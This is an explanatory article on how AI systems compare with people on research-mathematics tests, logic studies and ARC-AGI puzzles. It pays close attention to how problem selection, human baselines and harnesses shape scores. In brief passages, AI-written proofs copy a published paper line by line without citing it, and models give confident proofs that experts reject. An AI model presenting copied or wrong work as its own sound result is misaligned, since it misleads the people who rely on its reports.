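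The first round, in February, was an informal experiment in which anyone could try the problems for a week. AI systems solved at least six of the ten between them, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but the organisers found some of the proofs almost impossible to check and could not always tell how much people had helped. OpenAI said at least six of its proofs were probably correct, but its researchers had worked with feedback from human experts. The publicly available models GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think did much worse in the organisers' own trial. They produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

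For the second round, in May and June, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three harnesses from university teams, which called models such as ChatGPT and Gemini many times and checked the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the proofs, at least two per proof, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

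The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It scored six out of ten, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, in *Nature*). *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the score at six or seven, because some proofs were close to the line between minor and major revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five problems, and the four systems together solved seven.

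The proofs varied widely in quality. One problem, set by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, was based on a question about Möbius strips, the loops you get by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Schwartz had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about surfaces that, unlike paper, can stretch and shrink in certain ways. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Parts of some solutions followed his paper line by line, including its labels, without citing it.

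AI produced a correct proof for another problem, about an equation that describes a randomly fluctuating curve. The proof used a new approach and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told *Nature* that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature.

### Why the mathematicians scored ten out of ten

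No mathematician took the test in the second round. People had already solved all ten problems because the organisers only accepted problems that their authors had solved. Several news reports still treated the round as a victory for people. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* concluded that no model had matched a top mathematician.

The choice of problems can determine which side scores higher on a test. Suppose a group of mathematicians and an AI system try the same 20 problems. Each side solves ten, including six that both solve, so they are equally good on the full set. But on a test made from the ten problems the mathematicians solved, the mathematicians score ten and the AI system scores six. On a test made from the ten the AI system solved, the scores are reversed.

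The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several AI models in advance. They dropped two because the models found results in the literature that more or less settled them. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. This sensibly excluded questions that a good search could answer, but it also made the test harder for AI, while the human score could only be ten.

Each AI system also had a limit of 24 hours for all ten problems. The people who wrote one problem found their answer in a few hours, while two others worked on theirs for four or five months. Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, on his original Möbius strip question.

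One could get a real human score by giving each author the nine problems set by the others, with the same 24 hours. They would probably do badly, because the problems came from ten different fields. The mathematicians who set the problem about the fluctuating curve said that solving it took "the right mix of people", because some knew one technique and some another. First Proof shows how much of mathematicians' recent work AI systems can reproduce, but not whether the systems are better or worse than a typical mathematician. Most adults would not understand the questions, so a single correct proof would put a system ahead of them.

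### The third round

The third round took place in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. The organisers now scored correctness, clarity and citations separately. They also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong proof could cost more than no proof at all. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a correct solution. *Third Batch*, First Proof's page for the round, lists the models that each system used, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results:

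| System | Models used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved every problem. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. The systems may have improved, or the new problems may have suited them better, but ten problems are too few to tell. The drop in cost is easier to interpret. Running OpenAI's model on all ten problems cost $36, down from $117 in June, and running ProofCouncil cost $1,888, down from about $3,200.

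GPT-6 Astra produced very different results in different harnesses. ProofCouncil, which used it with other models, solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, while MerLean, which also used it, solved three fewer. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted only five proofs, three of them correct, and received zero for the five problems it left unanswered. Under the new marking scheme, a system that cannot find a proof scores higher by submitting nothing than by submitting an incorrect proof.

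According to Das, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems. But on First Proof's problems, every solution from the harness that used Kimi K3 contained major errors, and the referees thought it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. If Das's result is right, a perfect Olympiad score is weak evidence that a model can do research mathematics.

The proofs were better than in June but still had other flaws. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for clarity. The next round is due in January 2027.

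### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so people score zero on it by definition. AI systems solved several well-known open problems in 2026. In May, Castelvecchi reports, an OpenAI chatbot solved a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In the autumn, according to Mint, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and then several hundred other open problems.

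OpenAI published the results on these other problems in October. Jiang and colleagues examined the collection, which contained 719 manuscripts on 12 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. These figures do not show that the model solves about 9% of open problems (372 out of 4,000), because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, and one family can contain several results or several proofs of the same result.

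Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Such a check is strong evidence that a proof of the exact statement written in Lean is correct, but the paper's claim may still be wrong if it differs from that statement. The Lean proofs also leave out some claims. For one family, about the volumes of geometric shapes, they cover some of the main inequalities but not the more general ones that the manuscripts also claim to prove.

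The exact statement of a result matters. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, implies that none of the points where a certain function equals zero has a real part greater than 1/2. In its manuscript, OpenAI claims that, for a class of such functions, none of these points has a real part greater than 7/8. This would be a major advance if it is correct, but it is much weaker than the hypothesis. The Lean proof covers the main claim but not the applications later in the paper.

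Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem in geometry. OpenAI's catalogue doesn't link to a Lean proof for it, so mathematicians have to check the argument by reading it. The need for such checks became clear on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on related subjects because a sign error had invalidated a construction used in all three. Jiang and colleagues described the documentation for the results they examined, but did not rerun the Lean checks or vouch for the proofs.

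A list of successes also does not show how often a system fails. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao found a success rate of only 1% to 2% on Erdős's hundreds of open problems, with most successes on the easier ones. He made this estimate before OpenAI released its October collection, so the rate for the newest models may be much higher. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, regardless of who has solved them. Its results can therefore show how often a model succeeds on current research, which neither First Proof nor OpenAI's collection can.

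## How do AI systems score on tests of logic compared with people?

Most studies that compare AI systems with people on logic used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the best systems could do by October 2026. Even those models did well on short deductions that most people get wrong. The best of them also outscored a small group of students at solving detective stories, but did no better than people at a game that involved uncertain evidence.

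### Syllogisms

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues showed in 2024 that earlier language models shared people's belief bias. The best models of 2025 had almost none.

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. They started with 40 arguments in ordinary words and made three more versions of each: one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the order of the premises swapped, and one with both changes.

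Belief bias can be measured as accuracy when logic and belief agree, minus accuracy when they conflict. The models tested had an average gap of 10.8 percentage points, ranging from less than 2 for the best models to 46.9 for the worst. The people whom Evans, Barston and Pollard tested in 1983 had a gap of about 47 points, which is about the same as the most biased model's and larger than those of the rest.

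The two studies used different arguments, however. Half of the 160 syllogisms also contain invented words, so readers have no prior beliefs about their conclusions. Poddar and colleagues counted these conclusions as unbelievable, which probably made the average gap look smaller. Even if the true gap were twice as large, at about 22 points, it would be less than half the human gap.

The paper also concludes that models are much better at logic than at judging whether a statement is plausible. The experiment does not support this, because the researchers never asked the models about plausibility. They rescored the models' answers about validity as if the question had been whether the conclusion was plausible. Validity and plausibility agree in 82 of the 160 arguments, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% on this second measure.

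### The selection task

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 new versions of Wason's card puzzle. Half had arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, and half had rules about what someone must or must not do, such as *if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves*. A model had to choose both right cards and no others.

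Without seeing any worked examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 70% of the problems with arbitrary rules and all of those about obligations. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B solved 60% and 99%, and the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, solved 12.5% and 17.5%. Every model did better with obligations than with arbitrary rules, as people do. Among Griggs and Cox's students, 73% solved the drinking-age puzzle, and four of the nine models solved a larger share of the obligation problems.

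Three quarters of these problems contain a negation, which can make the puzzle easier for people, so the 70% can't be fairly compared with the share of people who solve the abstract puzzle, usually less than 10%. For example, only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule *if a card has a vowel on one side, then it does not have an even number on the other*, so the right cards are the A and the 4. Many people choose these cards anyway, because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers.

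The test uses four patterns of negation equally often. Someone who always picked the cards that the rule mentions would be right on one pattern and score 25%, more than the two weakest models scored on the arbitrary rules. The strongest models scored far above 25%, so they would probably beat most people on the same problems, but nobody has tested people on them.

Matching bias is psychologists' term for the habit of choosing the cards that the rule mentions, and Abe and colleagues found signs of it in the models too. With rules like the one about gloves, gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, wrongly chose the equivalent of the "gloves" card 45% of the time. When the rule forbade the action, that card became a correct choice, and the model picked it 95% of the time.

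Models' answers resemble people's, but less closely than one group of people's answers resemble another's. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 models through 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame for an accident. They compared the models' average answers with people's using the squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93.

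This shows that models and people often answer differently. It doesn't show which of them reasons better, because many of the questions have no correct answer, and where people make systematic errors, a model that reasoned perfectly would match them less well. The models became more similar to people over time, though much more slowly than they improved at mathematics and coding.

### Series and patterns from intelligence tests

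Intelligence tests include many short induction problems, such as filling a gap in a number series or working out which shape comes next in a grid (a matrix puzzle).

*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that gave 18 AI models a set of human intelligence tests from 1996. The largest models had estimated IQs of 111 to 131, and the smallest had 89 to 110. On the usual IQ scale (average 100, standard deviation 15), the largest models would fall between the 77th and 98th percentiles.

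Scores varied widely by type of question. The best models had an IQ of about 125 on text questions (95th percentile) but only about 103 on visual ones (58th percentile). None got more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles right, and none could count shapes hidden inside a larger figure. A model with a high overall IQ could therefore be worse than most people at some parts of the test.

The study was published in 2026, but its models include GPT-4 and Bing Chat, both from 2023. Models that get full marks in mathematics competitions would probably do much better on number series. The percentiles also depend on a self-scoring test that is 30 years old, and the people used to set its scale may not represent adults today.

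The study also shows how much scores can depend on the set-up. Bing Chat's "creative" mode scored higher than its "precise" and "balanced" modes, although all three used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. In another experiment, models tried again after a second model criticised their answers. Small models improved when the critic was a large model, but large models got worse when the critic was small.

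### Detective stories

Syllogisms and number series take only a few lines, but the mysteries in the board game *Watson & Holmes* require players to combine clues scattered over several pages. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned 11 of the game's cases into a 37-question benchmark. The texts are sold only in print, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

Each player reads an introduction and then visits about 15 locations in any order, finding new clues at each. The player answers the case's questions after the introduction and again after every location. Each answer gets 0 to 3 points. The progressive score averages the points over all stages, the final score counts only the last answers, and the overall score is the mean of the two.

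The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. They earned the London Living Wage for their time, and the best player on each case got double pay. Their scores and those of three OpenAI models were:

| | Progressive | Final | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
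| Average of the five students | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

The best models led mainly because they gave good answers early. Leelawat and Griffin report that GPT-5 made bold guesses from several slight clues that people tended to miss. By the end of a case, when everyone had seen all the evidence, the best student was only 0.11 points behind GPT-5. Someone who waited for the facts before naming a culprit could solve every case and still get a low progressive score.

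The AI model GPT-4.1 graded the answers. It agreed with a human marker 87% of the time, close to the 89% agreement between human markers. But the researchers checked this on sample answers they had written themselves, so the check would not detect any bias towards the way AI models write.

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that o3-pro and GPT-5 are in the top 5% of people. They assume that human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same average and spread as the five students' scores, which puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile. Five scores are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, and they give only a rough estimate of its average and spread. Accounting for the uncertainty in those two estimates, while still assuming a normal distribution, lowers GPT-5 to about the 92nd percentile. The paper's 95% interval, which also accounts for the choice of questions and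 variation between runs, extends from the 86th percentile to the 100th.

Another estimate assumes no bell curve and uses only the fact that GPT-5 beat all five students. If GPT-5 were better than exactly half of such students, it would beat five random ones with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. So it is very likely better at this game than most students like them. But a system at the 80th percentile would beat all five about a third of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-5 is in the top 5% rather than just the top 20%.

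The students may well be better at solving the cases than the average adult, since they study computer science at a leading university and volunteered after seeing an advertisement that mentioned detective cases. But some may not have tried their hardest. Students who took longer on a case tended to score higher, and Leelawat and Griffin suspect that the double payment discouraged those who thought they had no chance of winning it.

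The models' one weakness relative to the students was on longer cases, even though the longest was only about 4,000 words.

### Weighing uncertain evidence

People often have to decide what evidence to collect as well as what it means. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested both skills with a game. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, then has to name the 90% button. Some buttons may be unavailable on any turn.

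Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the odd one. If you press A and see red, A's chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. A second red raises it to 52%. But if the first press shows green, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 6%, because the odd button rarely shows green.

The best strategy is to press the available button that is most likely to be the odd one, and to name the most likely button at the end. It wins 68% of games on average, ranging from 42% of games with two presses to 83% of games with fifteen.

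The researchers split a player's shortfall from 68% into a sampling loss, from pressing the wrong buttons, and an inference loss, from drawing the wrong conclusion. To separate the two, they calculate how often someone who perfectly interpreted the evidence the player collected would win. If that figure is 62% and the player wins 55%, the sampling loss is 6 points and the inference loss is 7 points.

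Fifty people took part in a one-hour live competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games, making 4,600 in total. The models played a text version. Here are the losses in percentage points, with the win rates they imply:

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
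| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |

People were better than the models at choosing what to look at. Every model had a larger sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. Models with high reasoning effort were mostly better than people at interpreting what they saw.

With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 was clearly worse than people. With high effort, it was one point behind and GPT-5 mini was two points ahead. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, given the number of games. Neither model can therefore claim to be better or worse than people overall, and the averages do not show how many individuals each model beat. Most participants won between about 55% and 67% of their games, but the full range was from 37% to 77%. (The luckiest players could beat the best strategy's average because each played only 100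 games.)

People and models played under different conditions. People had an hour for 100 games, or 36 seconds per game. With high effort, gpt-oss-20b typically produced 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before a single button press. But the models could waste a turn by choosing an unavailable button, which the human version did not allow. This may explain part of the models' sampling loss.

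### Writing proofs

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes ProofGrid, a benchmark meant to catch this. Models have to write, check and repair logical proofs, and a computer program checks every step.

Here is an example of such a proof in ordinary words. Suppose we know that if the alarm is on, the door is locked. We also know that the door is not locked. To prove that the alarm is off, we assume that it is on. Then the door is locked, which contradicts what we know, so the alarm must be off. The same reasoning shows why people should turn over the 7 in Wason's puzzle.

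ProofGrid's problems use abstract symbols instead of everyday things such as alarms and doors, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Its 15 tasks range from basic exercises to problems that no model has solved. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On a harder one, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its smaller o4-mini scored 6%.

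Doing well at competition mathematics does not guarantee that a model will be reliable at formal logic. o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and about 22% on a set of FrontierMath problems, compared with 19% for the average team of human mathematicians on the FrontierMath set. But it was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid.

Many models used invalid steps in their proofs but rejected the same steps when the researchers showed them separately. In the alarm example, a model might write "the door is locked, so the alarm is on" in a proof, then correctly answer "no" when asked whether a locked door means the alarm is on. Some models also contradicted their own explanations or changed their verdict partway through an answer. On a task where they had to state their confidence, many were much too confident.

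The checker ignores small slips in notation and finds the first real error. Its results showed that the strongest models often had a sound plan for a proof but made a mistake in carrying it out.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare the models only with one another, so these scores cannot show whether the models are better than people at proofs. Most adults have never written a formal proof and would presumably score close to zero without training. Logic students would be a more interesting comparison, especially if researchers also checked how often the students reject their own steps.

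### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which claimed to have found a basic limit in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers used puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

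To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then puts the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

The models solved the short puzzles, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less working as the puzzles approached that length, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method did not prevent the drop. The Apple researchers concluded that the models could not reliably apply a general procedure.

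Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. One of its two main objections was that the longest solutions exceed the models' output limits, so a model would fail even with the right method. Models could solve large versions of the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a short program that prints the moves.

The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the Apple researchers counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

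Later in 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, tested both objections. The second held up completely. Given only river puzzles that have a solution, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. The first explained only part of the problem. Even when models could give the Tower of Hanoi solution in stages, they began to fail at about eight disks, although that solution takes 255 moves, which is well within their output limits.

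Arkoudas and Batzoglou left puzzles like this out of ProofGrid. They argue that very long solutions make it hard to tell poor reasoning from running out of space, and that the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests bookkeeping, because the solution repeats one fixed pattern. This seems right, although bookkeeping matters too, because a model that loses its place after 200 steps cannot be trusted with a 300-step argument.

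The dispute was about whether models fail, so it doesn't establish how they compare with people. Many people who understand the method would probably also make a mistake if they had to write down all 255 moves without disks in front of them.

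## Which reasoning puzzles are easy for people but hard for AI?

Some researchers have built tests from puzzles that ordinary people could solve but AI systems couldn't. The best known is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its annual competition, says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". There have been three versions, and by late 2026 the two newer ones were easy for the best AI systems too.

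### A grid puzzle

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then apply it to a new "before" grid.

In a simple puzzle, each "before" grid might show coloured blocks floating, and each "after" grid the same blocks lying at the bottom. Most people would quickly see that the blocks fall. Puzzles in the second version often combine several rules. One example in Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) has coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes. The solver has to cut away everything outside the frame, resize the shapes and fit each one into the matching hole.

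The puzzles need no language and very little knowledge. They rely on ideas that Chollet and colleagues consider innate, for example that objects persist and can be counted. When the researchers tested people on the second version, they found no clear link between scores and occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles.

But the puzzles favour people over machines in one respect because, as with other induction problems, the rule that counts as correct is the one a person would find natural.

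### The first version and brute force

The best program in the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best scores rose only to about 34%. Then, in late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the 88% run cost about $20,000 per puzzle.

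o3 reportedly passed the "nominal human baseline", but it is hard to say what share of people it outscored because there was little evidence about how people did on the hidden puzzles. Two people had tried them and scored 97% and 98%. Researchers had also tested online workers, but only on the public puzzles, which are generally easier.

Many of the puzzles could also be solved by brute force. The most successful entries in 2020 mostly searched through huge numbers of possible programs until one fitted the examples, and all the entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that most puzzles in the first version need only one or two steps of reasoning. Such puzzles may therefore mainly test a machine's computing power, even if they test insight in people.

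### The average tester and the panel

For the second version, the foundation paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles. They worked alone at computers in a conference room and earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The foundation used a puzzle to score AI systems only if at least two people had solved it.

Testers solved 62% of the grids they attempted, including those in puzzles the foundation later rejected. They solved 66% of the grids in the puzzles it kept, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues averaged the results puzzle by puzzle. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the average for "typical humans off the street" at 60% and reports that at least two people solved each puzzle.

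These two facts are compatible because a panel does much better than its average member. Suppose nine people try a puzzle, and each independently has a 60% chance of solving it:

- The chance that nobody solves it is 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%.
- The chance that exactly one person solves it is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸, or about 0.35%.
- The chance that at least two people solve it is therefore about 99.6%.

Across 100 such puzzles, each person would fail about 40, but the panel would fall short of its target of two solvers on fewer than one puzzle on average.

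Real testers' results aren't independent. If one person fails a puzzle, the next is more likely to fail it too, so the panel would miss its target more often than this calculation suggests. But the foundation removed the puzzles on which the panel fell short, so the panel's 100% partly reflects how the foundation chose the puzzles.

The panel's score is not comparable to an AI system's score from a single attempt. A system with a 60% chance of solving each puzzle in one attempt would also reach 99.6% if it had nine independent attempts per puzzle and needed only two correct answers.

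In May 2025 o3 scored 3% on the second version, far below the average tester. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores under 5% as meaningful, because a system can get them by luck or with crude shortcuts. The winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The foundation's 2026 competition gives that figure some support. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%.

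A score of 95% is almost certainly higher than most testers' scores. The testers averaged 60%, so if half of them had scored 95% or more, the other half would have averaged 25% or less.

It is less clear that these scores show an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The foundation gives models the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its working without being told which number meant which colour. It had evidently seen many ARC-AGI puzzles in training. The paper argues that developers could also have models generate and practise on millions of similar puzzles. The human testers had only a short tutorial on how to enter their answers.

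### Games without instructions

The third version consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a mouse click. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover by trial that the guards are dangerous. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

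The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They could try each game only once, for up to 30 minutes. The foundation excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through games with little effort, apparently because they misunderstood how the payment worked.

AI systems score points for finishing levels in few actions. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a person or machine learns new skills, and the foundation uses the number of actions to measure this. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level, meaning the upper-median number of actions among testers who finished it, and let *a* be the number that the AI system took. The system's score for the level is

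*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, gives this formula from the official scoring program. A system scores 1 if it matches the baseline, 0.25 if it takes twice as many actions, and 0.01 if it takes ten times as many. It scores 0 on any level it doesn't finish. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the square after the cap, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but that paper's explanation also puts the maximum at 1.15.

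Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the score for a game is the weighted average. Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A system finishes the first four in 10, 40, 30 and 80 actions and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

(1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 37%.

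A system's score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, which in this example is 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula counts only actions in the game, so a model isn't penalized for reasoning at length before it acts. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, rather than how much thought.

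Scores also depend on the choice of baseline. The foundation originally used the second-best tester, then switched to the median tester among those who finished the level. If the second-best tester took 20 actions and the median finisher took 30, a system that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The foundation reports that the change, together with a higher cap for each level, raised scores by only about half a percentage point. AI scores were then so low that any reasonable baseline would have given similar results.

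### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people out of a panel of about ten completed each game. A typical tester did much worse.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Only six games had a completion rate above 50%. The private games, which ARC Prize uses to score AI systems, are harder for both people and AI.

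In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the formula used for AI systems. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the foundation's completion rate of 42% suggests that the estimate is about right. The score should be a little higher than the completion rate because players get credit for the levels they finish in games they don't complete.

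So a system that scores 50% is roughly level with the average tester, rather than halfway to that level. The formula can also rank a system below the average tester even if it finishes games that most testers could not. A system that completed every public game but took twice the baseline number of actions on each level would score 25%, although in 15 of those 25 games most testers never reached the end.

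AI GameStore, another collection of games, compares AI systems with typical people more directly. According to *VISTA*, it divides a system's score on each game by the median human score and multiplies by 100, so a score above 100 is better than the median player's.

### One model, two scores

When the third version came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and the foundation reported a second score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

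The difference came from the harness. With the foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

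| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered much more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

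OpenAI had found the cause in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

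Astra did better with the Standard harness, partly because it kept better notes. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2", to record a planned change to one of the game's moving parts.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a very large improvement. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and concluded that the new model was about 13 times better. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that those two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

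The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter harness seems closer to the testers' conditions, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. But the testers had no notepad or exact record of earlier moves, so this harness may give the model a better memory than a person's.

Both scores suggest that Astra is better than the average tester at these games. Even with the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% on the private games, above the estimated human average of 48% on the easier public ones. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but people would presumably score lower on the private games.

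The Provider Adapter result is much stronger evidence that Astra beats most people. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Because the baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish a level, beating it means beating more than half of the people who tried. The benchmark score can't show how large this lead is, because its formula gives little credit for beating the baseline and caps each game's score at 100%.

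Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has done slightly better. Faisal reports that it scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

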